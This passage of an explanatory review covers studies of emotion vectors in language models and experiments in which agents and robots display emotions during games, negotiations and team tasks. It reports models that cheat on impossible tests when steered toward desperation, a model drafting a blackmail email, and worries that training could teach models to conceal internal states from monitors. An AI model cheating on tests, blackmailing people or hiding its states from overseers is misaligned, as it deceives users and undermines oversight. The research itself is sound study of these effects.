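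This failure does not prove that lasting states are absent, since the model could store them in a form that the detector cannot read. A person who has had bad news stays sad even while reading a cheerful sentence, but a model may not need a lasting state of this kind, because it can look back at the earlier text each time it writes and work out a suitable tone. The agent in the averaging example could therefore hold its group at a constant mood without having a constant mood inside it.

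### Replication and rival explanations

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B without assistant training, using 205,200 new stories, again written by Claude. In Sonnet 4.5, the main dimension along which the emotion vectors differed had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of its intensity. In Gemma, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.67. Hollowell counts only the pleasantness result as replicated, because the intensity result appeared only with the full list of words and in later layers.

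The replication supports the view that models acquire these representations in pretraining, but an orderly arrangement of emotions is weak evidence of anything resembling emotion. Hollowell found much of this arrangement already in the fixed numbers that Gemma assigns to each token before processing any context. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected something like this and treated the arrangement as a check on their method. Their important claim is that the vectors influence behaviour, but Hollowell did not test steering.

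Hollowell also found that the vectors are unreliable on single words. In ordinary documents, 90 of the 171 vectors were most active on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the strongest passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". The emotion vectors still generally picked out suitable passages, and they did better than randomly chosen directions. But Sofroniew and colleagues propose monitoring agents for surges of desperation, and a monitor that reacted to single tokens would raise many false alarms.

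*Breaking Bad* (2026) steered a model using a vector for "task badness", the sense that a task is going badly. Moderate steering moved the rate of cheating on an impossible task between 39 and 97 percent. The paper attributes this to a change in persistence, which it distinguishes from mere desperation. Subtracting too much of the vector left the model largely unable to recognise failure. A fall in cheating is therefore an improvement only if the model can still recognise that the tests have failed, as it could under moderate steering.

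*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises the possibility that the vectors represent situations rather than emotions. A story about a desperate character is usually also about a deadline, a debt or a last chance, so the "desperate" vector might represent a situation in which ordinary methods have run out. Adding it could then lead the model to take shortcuts without involving an emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues checked that steered models do not invent events from the stories, which rules out the simplest version of this idea. But they did not separate desperation from desperate circumstances, and their own description of the vectors includes situations likely to provoke an emotion. On either reading, what the model displays differs from what drives its behaviour.

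### Emotion deflection

In an appendix, Sofroniew and colleagues studied texts that imply an emotion the speaker does not express. In one dialogue, Cameron has lost a promotion to a less experienced colleague and is privately desperate over medical bills, but calmly tells a co-worker that the colleague will do well. The researchers paired each of 15 hidden emotions with each of the other 14 as the displayed one, generated 100 dialogues for each pair, and extracted vectors for the hidden emotions.

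Steering suggested that these vectors represent the act of not expressing an emotion that the situation implies, rather than the hidden emotion itself. When the model was unsteered, a character whose life was in danger openly said he was afraid. With the hidden-fear vector added, he denied being afraid of anything. The researchers therefore call these "emotion deflection" vectors. They point in very different directions from the ordinary vectors for the same emotions.

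When users insulted the model, it usually answered calmly, and the anger-deflection vector became active during its reply while the ordinary anger vector did not. The same thing happened when it drafted a polite blackmail email. These cases do not show that the model was secretly angry. Steering with the deflection vectors had little or no effect on blackmail, although one would expect hidden anger to affect it. The vectors also became active on some strongly positive messages, which the researchers could not explain.

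Even on this cautious reading, the finding matters for surface acting because Sonnet 4.5 represents the difference between a character who is calm and one who is only acting calm. It can apply this representation to its own replies as well as to characters in a story.

### Training away distress

A company that sells an agent for team chats has a reason to train it not to sound upset. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that such training might leave the model's representations of emotion in place and teach it to conceal them, and that this habit could spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty. They argue for models that make emotional influences visible. They did not test the warning, but *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) tested it in part. The two projects are not fully independent, since Saunders worked on both.

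Soligo and colleagues gave nine models tasks, many of them impossible, and rejected their answers over several turns. Another model scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. The average score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 to 5.5 by the eighth turn. More than 70 percent of its eight-turn conversations reached 5 or higher, compared with under 1 percent for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Some of Gemma's replies broke down into pleas and rows of sad faces. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed coherent but apologised at length for its "frankly astounding inability" to solve a puzzle.

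Differences in how often models express distress appear to come from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed distress at similar rates when continuing the same text. Post-training increased the rate in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. How upset an agent sounds after criticism may therefore depend more on its developer's choices than on how badly the work is going. Sofroniew and colleagues found that post-training also changed Sonnet 4.5, strengthening its representations of "brooding" and "gloomy" and weakening those of "playful" and "enthusiastic".

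Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma to favour the calmer reply in each of 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35 to 0.3 percent across all their tests, including those without numbers, and scores in mathematics and reasoning did not fall. The training was better at preventing escalating distress than at stopping it once it had begun. When the researchers started the model partway through an extremely frustrated reply, 38 percent of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

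To test whether the training had only hidden the distress, the researchers first limited which of the model's layers it could change. Changing only the last 20 layers had little effect, although this might have been enough if the training needed to alter only the wording. Changing a few middle layers worked almost as well as changing all of them. The researchers also measured how strongly the middle layers favoured about 1,200 emotion words while the model processed a long, frustrated conversation. By the end of the first turn, anger in the original model averaged 0.6 standard deviations above its usual level. When the trained model processed the same text, no negative emotion rose above 0.2.

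This is evidence against concealment in Gemma, but it comes from one model and one training method. A measure based on emotion words could miss a representation that affects behaviour without making those words more likely, and Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent record of hidden emotion to check the measure against. They also suggest that Gemma's incoherent breakdowns may mean it cannot manage its displays strategically, whereas a more capable model might. They did not measure whether the calmer Gemma cheated less, so the case that most worried Sofroniew and colleagues, a model that writes calmly while cutting corners, remains untested. The warning is still a reasonable hypothesis, but the only close test so far did not support it.

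### Whether anything is felt

None of these experiments measured felt emotion, and what they imply about it depends on what a feeling is.

Some theories hold that emotions depend on a living body. William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the perception of bodily changes, so people feel afraid because they tremble. Later writers, such as the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, connect feelings to the way an organism keeps itself alive. A language model has no heartbeat or hormones to perceive and no body to keep alive. On these theories, its "afraid" vector would represent the concept of fear, but the model would not feel fear. Critics reply that many people with spinal injuries still report strong emotions despite losing much of their bodily sensation. Defenders can answer that those people still have a living body and a brain that regulates it.

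Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever the system is made of. The "desperate" vector partly fits this description because failure makes it more active and adding it makes drastic action more likely. Hollowell describes related work by Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, who found a direction in a model's activations that reflects how well things are going in terms of reward. This direction lined up closely with the pleasant–unpleasant dimension of emotion vectors extracted by the same story method.

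A functionalist may still think that the vectors fall far short of playing the full role of an emotion. Human emotions usually last, belong to one individual and affect attention, memory and planning together. In Sonnet 4.5, the vectors' activity changes with the current passage, and the model uses the same vectors for every character. The "desperate" vector became active when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair quiet. If this activity were enough for a feeling, the model would have felt desperate just by reading the email, and few functionalists would accept that.

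Agnostics think the available evidence cannot settle whether a model feels anything. People usually attribute feelings to one another based on behaviour and shared biology. A model has learned its emotional behaviour from human writing, so it would produce much the same words whether or not it felt anything. Its reports about itself have the same weakness, and steering can alter them. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model how it felt while steering it strongly with "angry", it answered that it was functioning properly and ready to help. They are agnostic themselves and say their results do not address subjective experience.

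People who hold any of the three views can accept every figure in these studies, including the rise in cheating from 5 to 70 percent. More steering experiments could show a functionalist whether the role is more complete than it now appears. They would not persuade someone who thinks feeling requires a body, and an agnostic would still want to know why any particular role should be accompanied by experience. If the dispute is ever settled, the answer may affect whether an agent's apology counts as deceptive and whether the agent deserves moral concern.

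## Experiments with one person and one agent

The simplest way to study how an agent's emotional displays affect people is to pair one person with one agent, keep the agent's decisions the same for every participant, and vary only the emotion it displays. Most of these experiments are games with small prizes. Because participants have to give up points to favor a smiling agent, their choices are better evidence of its influence than friendly ratings on a questionnaire.

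### Three games

The experiments with Ethan used the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, players earn 6 points each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the other player gets nothing.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but real responders often refuse low ones. Terada and Takeuchi (2017), in *Emotional Expression in Simple Line Drawings of a Robot's Face*, cite a review of 75 results in which proposers offered 40 percent of the sum on average and responders rejected 16 percent of offers.

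In the trust game, one player gives part of a sum to another. The experimenter triples the amount given, and the receiver decides how much to return. A player who gives 10 coins and gets back half of the resulting 30 gains 5, but the receiver can keep all 30.

### Angry messages from a supposed buyer

The best-known experiment on anger in bargaining used only typed messages. *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004) describes students negotiating by computer with a buyer that they believed was another student but that was actually a script. Van Kleef's doctoral thesis, *Emotion in social conflict* (2004), gives the procedure in detail.

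In the first experiment, 128 students in Amsterdam each played the seller of a batch of mobile phones and negotiated the price, warranty and service contract with a buyer. The best deal was worth 760 points. More points meant more tickets in a lottery, but only sellers who reached an agreement could enter, so they had reasons both to hold out and to settle. The buyer made the same six offers to every seller.

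After the first, third and fifth rounds, the seller read a note about what the buyer intended to offer next. In one group the first note also contained the words "this offer makes me really angry", in another it expressed happiness with the offer, and in a third it expressed no emotion. The notes included typing errors so that they would look as if a person had written them. Sellers learned that the buyer did not know the seller could see the notes, so they had little reason to suspect a bluff.

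| Buyer's notes | Average demand (points) | Points conceded from first to last round | Seller's own anger (1–5) | Positive impression of the buyer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 490 | 210 | 3.16 | 1.68 |
| No emotion | 540 | 173 | 2.48 | 2.75 |
| Happy | 553 | 122 | 1.95 | 3.55 |

These figures omit ten students who settled early. The published test implies that the buyer's emotion accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in average demands. Students gave the angry buyer the best terms, although they also had the worst impression of that buyer.

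Sellers who faced an angry buyer became angrier themselves, as emotional contagion predicts. They still conceded more than the other sellers, although they should have conceded less if their own anger had governed their bargaining. A second experiment, with 103 students, found that sellers conceded because they used the buyer's emotion to estimate the buyer's limit and adjusted their demands to avoid ending with no deal. Van Kleef concludes that strategic considerations can outweigh contagion, but allows that some of the sellers' anger may have come from having conceded so much.

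### Displays that fit the partner's conduct

The sellers did not know the buyer's limits, so an angry note seemed informative. In the 2020 experiment by de Melo and Terada, players of the prisoner's dilemma could also learn from their partner's moves. The generous partner always cooperated after the player cooperated, while the extortionate one did so only 54 to 69 percent of the time, depending on its own last move.

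Cooperative displays raised cooperation with the generous partner, with an effect size (*r*) of 0.23. This measure runs from 0, for no difference, to 1, and psychologists conventionally call 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. With the extortionate partner, the published test implies an *r* of about 0.06. In the experiment as a whole, the partner's strategy had a far larger effect than its displays. Setting other factors aside, strategy accounted for 22.5 percent of the variation in cooperation and displays for 2.4 percent.

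Players found the two partners' competitive displays about equally genuine and doubted only the extortionate partner's friendly ones. They may have dismissed its regret as false, or they may not have needed it to judge the partner's intentions, because repeatedly taking the larger share left little doubt about them. de Melo and Terada mention both explanations, but their experiment cannot separate them.

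The match between an agent's emotional display and its behavior also mattered in a study of openly artificial agents. In *The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation* (Antos, De Melo and colleagues, 2011), 88 people bargained with computer agents over 12 virtual coins. Selfish agents offered a single low-value coin each time, while reciprocating agents gave more when the participant had given more. Participants bargained with three agents that followed the same strategy but differed in their emotional displays, then chose one as a partner for a trust game.

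Among the reciprocating agents, participants chose one with a constant smile 25 percentage points more often than one with a constant angry expression. Among the selfish agents, they preferred the angry one by the same margin. They showed no significant preference between expressions for two other strategies, but the theory made no clear prediction for those. One of these agents, for example, made fair offers, which suited a smile, but never changed them, which suited an angry expression.

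In this experiment, trust means the choice of a partner. The displays had no effect on how many coins participants then entrusted to the agent they had chosen. Whether the agent smiled or looked angry also made no difference to how much people conceded while bargaining. Antos and colleagues suggest that the agents' offers were so predictable that their faces added no information. The experiment did not vary predictability, so this is a guess, and the Dutch result counts somewhat against it, because that buyer's anger won concessions even though its offers were also fixed in advance. However, the Dutch sellers believed they faced a person, which is one obvious difference between the experiments.

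A selfish agent's misleading smile did keep people bargaining for about two rounds longer on average before they accepted its terms or gave up. Antos and colleagues think the smile made the agent look willing to cooperate.

The timing of a display may explain why a smile sometimes makes people react less harshly to bad conduct and sometimes more harshly. Torre, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Audio-Visual Smiles on Social Influence*, point out that smiles softened people's reactions in experiments where people saw the smile before they had to respond. In games such as de Melo's, the display follows a choice. A smile before a betrayal can suggest that the next move will be friendly, while a smile afterward looks like gloating.

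### Whether people must believe in a human behind the face

Colleagues in a team chat generally know that the agent is software. If people treat computers socially, as Reeves and Nass claim, this knowledge should make little difference. The psychologist Jim Blascovich and his colleagues argued instead that the more people believe a mind controls a virtual character, the more it influences them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to act more selfishly when computers were among the players. That survey covers computer players in general, whether or not they display emotion.

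de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale (2013), in *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, tested the two views directly. They told some participants that their partner was a program designed to make decisions as people do, and others that it was an anonymous fellow participant. Everybody in fact played against the same script with the same animated faces. One experiment used 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the partner's joy and regret signalled either cooperative or competitive aims. The other adapted the Dutch phone negotiation, with an angry or neutral face in place of the typed notes.

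Terada and Takeuchi made a similar comparison with the ultimatum game. Participants used a slider to offer the responder a share of 100 points, worth about ten dollars in total. In one study the responder was a small robot with a line-drawn face on a screen. For half of the participants, the corners of its mouth rose and fell with the offer, while for the others the mouth stayed straight. A second study showed the same drawings on a computer display as the supposed reactions of an acquaintance in another room.

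| Game and displays compared | People analysed | Declared machine | Supposed human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperative and competitive faces | 84 | 64% and 54% cooperation (*r* = 0.18) | 73% and 55% cooperation (*r* = 0.33) |
| Phone negotiation, angry and neutral faces | 72 | 167 and 157 points conceded (*r* = 0.03) | 287 and 102 points conceded (*r* = 0.50) |
| Ultimatum game, moving and fixed mouths | 26 with the robot, 38 with the supposed human | 51.6 and 38.7 points offered (*r* = 0.45) | 51.1 and 40.2 points offered (*r* = 0.43) |

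The values of *r* for the ultimatum game are calculations from the published averages and spreads.

In both experiments by de Melo and colleagues, the displays had a statistically significant effect only when participants believed they faced a human. Terada and Takeuchi found a significant effect of about the same size with the robot as well. Ten of the 13 people who saw the robot's mouth move realised that a program was simply tracking their slider, but this group still made higher offers.

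The conflict is smaller than it looks, at least for the prisoner's dilemma. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even though the two effects do not reliably differ. *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch) reports the same figures and also tests the difference between the effects for agents and supposed humans, which was not significant (*p* = 0.486). Only 39 of the 84 people played against a declared agent, and a test on a group that small would miss a true effect of 0.18 about four times in five. The evidence is therefore compatible with joy and regret having a modest effect when a declared agent displays them.

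The negotiation gives stronger evidence that it matters whether people believe their partner is human. Anger from a partner presented as human drew 185 extra points of concessions, while anger from a declared agent drew about 10. de Melo and colleagues did not report a test of that difference either. A rough calculation from their averages and test values gives a difference of 176 points, with a standard error of about 74. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large in about one experiment in fifty. Antos and colleagues also found that anger from declared agents won no concessions.

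A possible reason is that people infer different things from anger and regret. In a negotiation, anger is useful mainly as a sign that the other party may walk away. People may doubt that a program has a limit it cares about, or assume that its next offer will be the same whatever emotion it displays. In the prisoner's dilemma, regret suggests how the partner will choose next, and a program's display can predict its choices as well as a person's can. None of these experiments tested this explanation, but it fits the pattern better than a general rule that people ignore machines' emotions.

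The robot's face may have had a large effect simply because participants used it as a gauge and stopped the slider where the face looked neutral. The mouth was straight at an even split, and the average offer with a moving mouth was close to 50 in both studies. Terada and Takeuchi acknowledge this possibility and propose a test in which the neutral face corresponds to a different offer. They also ran the robot and human versions as separate studies, with the face in a different place and an acquaintance as the supposed human partner. The nearly equal effects therefore do not rule out that the partner's identity mattered.

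A much larger experiment supports a middle position. In *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing*, de Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues (2018) recruited 281 people online. Each met 18 partners, half supposedly human and half declared to be algorithms, whose displays were cooperative, neutral or competitive. To ensure that everyone saw the relevant displays, the software made the participant's first two choices with each partner, and only the third counted as a result.

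With other factors set aside, displays accounted for 5.8 percent of the variation in cooperation and the partner's supposed identity for 5.2 percent. People cooperated more with supposed humans than with algorithms when the display was cooperative or neutral, but equally little with both when it was competitive. This suggests that a friendly display leads to less cooperation when it comes from a declared machine, while a hostile one does just as much harm. The 5.8 percent combines both kinds of partner, so it does not measure the effect of a declared algorithm's displays alone. Meeting 18 partners in a row probably made people pay more attention to the faces, since little else distinguished one partner from the next.

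Other work is more encouraging for agents identified as machines. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite research by de Melo in which agents that displayed emotions such as joy and sadness received almost as much cooperation as people did, and more than agents without emotional cues. The earliest experiments with virtual faces provide little guidance on this question, however, because de Melo and colleagues acknowledge that they referred to their characters by names such as Ethan without stating clearly whether a person or a program controlled them. Some participants who responded to Ethan's regret may have thought a person was expressing it.

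Participants may not believe what they are told about their partner, even when they are told clearly. In the two 2013 experiments, partners described as human scored less than one point higher than those described as agents on a seven-point scale of how human-like they seemed. Some participants probably doubted that they were playing with another person, which would make the effect of believing in a human partner look smaller than it is.

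### A robot that made people more anxious

Emotional displays do not always increase cooperation. In *The Emotional Dilemma* (Becker, Rueda and colleagues, 2023), participants at the University of Hamburg played 16 rounds with the humanoid robot NICO. In each round, both players entrusted between one and ten coins to the other, and each then decided whether to keep or return the coins received. Returned coins were doubled for their owner. The robot returned the participant's coins in every round except the eighth, after which it said it had perhaps tried too hard to maximise its own coins.

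With 20 participants, the robot reacted with happy or sad faces, gestures and exclamations, such as a cheer when they returned its coins or a disappointed "Owww" when they kept them. With the other 21, it used neutral expressions and gestures and reported the same events flatly. People who played with the emotional robot reported anxiety about 0.9 standard deviations higher than those who played with the neutral one. They entrusted it with an average of 6.4 coins a round, compared with 6.9 for the neutral robot, and returned its coins 71 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent.

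The anxiety result is fairly convincing for such a small study. It remains significant after correcting for the dozen questionnaire measures that Becker and colleagues compared. The results for trust and cooperation are weaker. Their published spreads indicate that the tests treated each of more than 650 rounds as a separate observation, although one person's 16 choices are closely related. The difference in coins was also only about 0.2 standard deviations of the round-by-round amounts.

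The correlations Becker and colleagues report do not support their argument that anxiety lowered trust. Participants' anxiety was almost unrelated to how many coins they entrusted (−0.03) and only weakly related to how often they cooperated (−0.13, not significant). People who badly wanted to win entrusted and returned fewer coins, whichever robot they faced. The experiment also encouraged competition, since participants were trying to get the highest score on a public leaderboard.

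This robot may have fared worse than de Melo's cooperative faces partly because of what its displays expressed. When Ethan showed regret after exploiting someone, he revealed something about his own intentions. NICO's cheers and groans praised or reproached the participant for what they had just done. NICO's conduct had already shown its generosity, and a person can find such reactions uncomfortable without learning anything from them about what the robot will do next.

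Other experiments with physical robots have also had mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite one by Takahashi and others in which a humanoid robot's emotional expressions encouraged cooperation, and another by Hsieh and Cross in which people cooperated about equally with a sad robot and an angry one.

### Faked anger

The buyer in the Dutch experiment had no feelings, but the sellers thought its anger was real. *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and van Kleef, 2013) examines how people respond to a person who is only acting. In a face-to-face negotiation, surface-acted anger led the other party to demand more than showing no emotion did. People trusted the actor less, and this loss of trust accounted for their higher demands.

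A second experiment used video and added deep acting, in which the negotiator actually feels the anger. Faked anger again raised demands, while real anger lowered them because it made the negotiator seem tougher. *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool*, in Pacific Standard, describes an experiment of this kind with a would-be car buyer. People asked the highest price after watching faked anger, a lower price after the neutral video, and the lowest after real anger.

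Faking an emotion may also do harm after the bargaining ends. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* (Campagna and colleagues, 2016) describes four studies in which false anger brought little immediate benefit and did lasting damage to the relationship. The damage came from what they call blowback, in which one negotiator's pretended anger provokes real anger and both sides lose trust. They note that feigned anger appears effective when a computer program or an actor delivers it. Such experiments usually end with the deal, before either side has to carry it out or work with the other again.

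These findings complicate the case for having an agent display anger to get its way. Anger helped in the Dutch experiment, where people accepted it as real, but the work on faking shows that it can backfire when they don't. Neither case may apply to an agent that everyone knows is software. In the negotiation by de Melo and colleagues, people did not concede less to the declared agent when it showed anger than when its face was neutral. They seem to have ignored the anger. But only 40 people faced a declared agent, and the 95 percent confidence interval for anger's effect runs from about 83 points fewer conceded to about 102 more, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or a moderate backlash.

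Feigned anger in bargaining is also more hostile than most emotional displays. People may be more tolerant of feigned cheerfulness from an agent whose job is to be pleasant, but Campagna and colleagues' results are a reason to measure how people feel after several weeks as well as after one session.

### From scripted faces to language models

Most of the agents in these experiments were animated faces that followed a script, and their designs predate language-model agents. Even NICO, in a 2023 study, chose from 56 prepared sentences to comment on the participant's decisions. None of these agents could explain why it displayed anger or answer a participant who asked whether its regret was sincere.

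In *The impact of expressing emotion within explainable AI in human-agent teamwork* (Wang, 2024), a master's thesis, participants searched for disaster victims in a simulation with an agent that explained its actions, which is a somewhat closer parallel to office work. Adding emotion to the explanations made people like the agent more and see it as more alive and more human-like. People who liked the agent more tended to trust it more, but those who saw it as more human-like tended to trust it less. The study found no direct effect of the emotional displays on team performance. People sent more messages to the emotional agent, and teams performed better when the person sent more messages, though this may be because participants who were already doing well had more to report.

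In a replication with a language model, an instruction to sound angry or regretful may also change the model's offers, much as steering Sonnet 4.5 towards an emotion changed how often it cheated. Scripted agents avoid this problem because an experimenter can change Ethan's smile without changing his next move. The safest design would fix the offers in advance and let the model write only the messages around them. Researchers could then let the model control both and see how much of the effect came from changes in its offers.

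Such an experiment should also tell participants plainly whether they are facing a person or an agent, and check afterwards whether they believed it. It would need far more people per condition than the older negotiation experiment, which had about 20. Just to compare two displays, it would need about 240 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.18, the size of the uncertain result for declared agents in the prisoner's dilemma.

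### What a pair leaves out

When one person works with one agent, the person who sees an emotional display is also the person it concerns, so nobody is in Marek's position of reading praise meant for a colleague. These experiments also measure only how the person treats the agent, so they cannot show how teammates treat one another after a display.

In a group, other members could make an effect found with one person larger or smaller. If one member laughs at an agent's joke, others may laugh too, while a member who points out that the agent apologises every day may persuade the others to ignore its apologies. Participants who chose between smiling and angry agents for a trust game could drop the ones they disliked, but a single member of a shared channel usually cannot.

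Group experiments are also harder to run. Three people in one channel influence one another, so researchers cannot treat their reactions as three independent results. The 84 people in the prisoner's dilemma experiment would make only 28 groups of three, or seven for each combination of display and supposed identity.

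## Experiments with robots in small groups

When a robot apologises to one person at a table, the others hear it too. Researchers can record how they all talk afterwards to check whether the display changed people's behaviour toward one another or only their opinion of the robot. The best evidence of a change in behaviour comes from *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020). The researchers put three people in a team with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and timed everything the people said.

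### A robot that admitted its mistakes

The team played 30 rounds of a railway-building game on tablets. In each round, every player had to lay eight pieces of track along the most efficient route, and the team succeeded only if all four players did. The researchers made each player, including the robot, fail twice. They made the human players fail by giving them no piece that fitted, and these players felt responsible for the failures.

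In some groups the robot ended each round with a vulnerable remark. It admitted an error ("Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round"), told a story about its soccer team or made a corny joke about railways. In other groups it made a neutral remark, such as the percentage of rounds completed, and never acknowledged its mistakes. In the rest it said nothing at the end of a round. Technical faults reduced the sample from 195 people to 153, in 51 groups.

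| Average per person | Vulnerable robot | Neutral robot | Silent robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking time over the whole game | 254 seconds | 124 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Time spent responding to other people, per round | 4.0 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| Inequality of talking time (0 = equal shares) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Imbalance between the two human teammates addressed (0 = equal) | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

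People in groups with the vulnerable robot talked about twice as much, mostly to one another. Of the time they spent addressing a teammate, 88 percent went to other people and 12 percent to the robot, almost the same split as with the neutral robot. The total was still small, at 254 seconds over 30 rounds, or about eight seconds a round.

Members of a group influence one another, so a standard correction divides the number of people by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the share of the variation that lies between groups. If *ρ* were 0.5, for illustration, 153 people in threes would provide about as much information as 77 people tested separately. Traeger and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for this influence, and the difference in talking time was still clear (*p* = 0.001 against the neutral robot and 0.004 against the silent one).

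The evidence that the effect grew during the game is weaker. Talking time rose faster with the vulnerable robot than with the neutral one, but not detectably faster than with the silent one.

The vulnerable robot also did no better than the neutral one at getting people to share the conversation equally. Inequality was measured as 1.5 × |*s* − 1/3|, where *s* is one person's share of the group's talking time, so the score is 0 for somebody who speaks for exactly a third of the time and 1 for somebody who does all the talking. The average score with the silent robot was 0.25, which is about 17 percentage points away from an equal share. With either of the speaking robots, the average person was about nine percentage points away.

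Traeger and colleagues write in their abstract that groups with the vulnerable robot spread their conversation "somewhat more equally" than the control groups. This is true of the comparison with the silent robot, but a robot that only reported the score had much the same effect, so the emotional remarks were apparently not needed to produce it.

In written comments after the game, people with the vulnerable robot described their groups as more positive and more fun, but not more supportive, than people in the other groups did. The team's score is a poor guide to whether the extra talk helped, because the researchers had planned so many of the failures. Traeger and colleagues also describe an earlier, more limited version of the experiment. In that version, the robot's vulnerability made people more likely to explain their own mistakes and to console their teammates, and consoling a teammate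 is better evidence of support than talking for longer.

### What counted as vulnerable

The vulnerable remarks combined self-disclosure, personal stories and humour. When 210 online judges compared pairs of remarks, they picked the intended one as more vulnerable nearly three times out of four, but this doesn't show which of the three elements made people talk more. A joke can make people laugh, and a story gives strangers something to discuss. An admission of error also tells the team who caused the failure, which the neutral robot never did. Any of these could increase conversation even if the players didn't see much emotion in the robot's words.

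To separate the effects of jokes, stories and admissions of error, researchers would have to test each one alone in different groups, ideally including some admissions without an apology. Traeger and colleagues think the remarks made people more comfortable talking to their teammates. This is plausible, since 73 percent of the participants had very low familiarity with the others in their group. Ines, Marek and Joy already know one another, so they might benefit less from such remarks.

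What a robot talks about may also matter. The robot that made people anxious in a two-player trust game reacted to what its partner had just done, while this one mostly talked about itself and the team.

### The same words in a different mood

Whereas Traeger and colleagues varied what the robot said, de Rooij, van den Broek and colleagues kept the robot's words the same and varied its delivery in *Co-Creating with a Robot Facilitator* (2024). They had 110 students, in 29 groups, work through five tasks on student health. A Nao robot introduced the tasks and kept time while a researcher controlled it remotely. To show a positive mood, it spoke in a joyful voice with its head up, coloured lights in its eyes and large, quick gestures. To show a negative mood, it spoke slowly in a low voice with its head down, its eyes dark and its gestures small. After each task, the students rated the robot,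 their own mood and the group's work.

| Average rating (1–5) | Negative robot | Neutral robot | Positive robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How positive the robot seemed | 3.49 | 3.71 | 4.17 |
| How positive the student felt | 3.79 | 3.79 | 3.92 |
| Cooperation with other members | 4.53 | 4.32 | 4.43 |
| Satisfaction with the group's process | 4.51 | 4.28 | 4.41 |
| Sense of having contributed | 4.37 | 4.30 | 4.41 |

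Students with the positive robot felt only 0.13 points better than the others, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the ratings for cooperation and satisfaction were highest with the negative robot. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's subtitle, "Robot Expressions Cause Mood Contagion Enhancing Collaboration, Satisfaction, and Performance".

The claim depends on an analysis that divides the robot's effect into two parts. The positive robot seemed 0.473 points more positive than the neutral one, and each extra point of perceived positivity went with a 0.485-point better mood in the student. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of 0.229, which was statistically significant. The remaining direct effect, −0.099, was not significant. The two effects sum to 0.13, the same small difference as in the averages.

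De Rooij and colleagues interpret the indirect effect as emotional contagion. But, like Barsade, they randomly assigned only the display. A student who was already enjoying the session might well have rated the robot as more cheerful, especially because both ratings came from the same questionnaire.

The evidence about teamwork is weaker still. De Rooij and colleagues planned to measure collaboration with one question about cooperation and another about conflict, but the answers agreed so poorly that they used only the first. They measured performance by asking students whether they had contributed and whether the result reflected their contributions. Ratings were also high in every condition, which left little room for improvement. The experiment shows that the robot's manner changed how students saw it, but it provides little evidence that their moods changed and did not measure how they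 behaved toward one another.

### Pride and shame on behalf of a team

People can feel group-based emotions, such as a football supporter's pride in their team's goal. Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2018), in *Group-based Emotions in Teams of Humans and Robots*, tried to reproduce such emotions in a card-playing robot. Its software classified each play by its own side as deserving praise or blame and identified who was responsible. In the individual version, a good play by the robot's partner produced admiration and a bad one reproach. In the group version, the software attributed the partner's play to the team, so the same plays produced pride or shame. After a poor card from its partner, the individual robot might say "With that move, I cannot win", while the group robot might say "We were not so good this time".

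The researchers tested the two versions with 48 students in 24 sessions. In each session, two students played against each other, each with a different robot as a partner. *Group Intelligence on Social Robots*, a doctoral thesis (Correia, 2020), reports the full results. On seven-point scales, students with the group robot identified more with their team (5.94 versus 5.22) and trusted it more (5.45 versus 4.62). They also liked the robot more (4.33 versus 3.49 out of 5), but did not find it significantly more intelligent or humanlike.

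Talking like a member of the team made a fairly large difference to identification in the card game, almost as large as the difference winning made in another experiment in the thesis. In that experiment, each person played a cooperative game with two robots, and those whose team won identified with it 0.8 points more than those whose team lost. However, the two experiments had different participants and tasks.

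It is less clear which part of the robot's talk mattered. The group robot expressed pride about 15 times a session, compared with 6 for the individual robot, and never reproached its partner. The students may have liked the lack of criticism more than the word "we". Both robots also sat at the same table, so a student whose robot boasted "I played incredibly well!" could hear the other robot praise its whole team, which may have widened the gap.

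These results come only from questionnaires about the robot and the team it formed with one person, so they do not show whether the two students treated each other differently. The students were also opponents, whereas everybody in an office team is on the same side. Shared shame could still cause trouble in an office team. If the agent had written that "we" missed the deadline, Marek might have objected that he had met it.

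### Robots that respond to mistreatment

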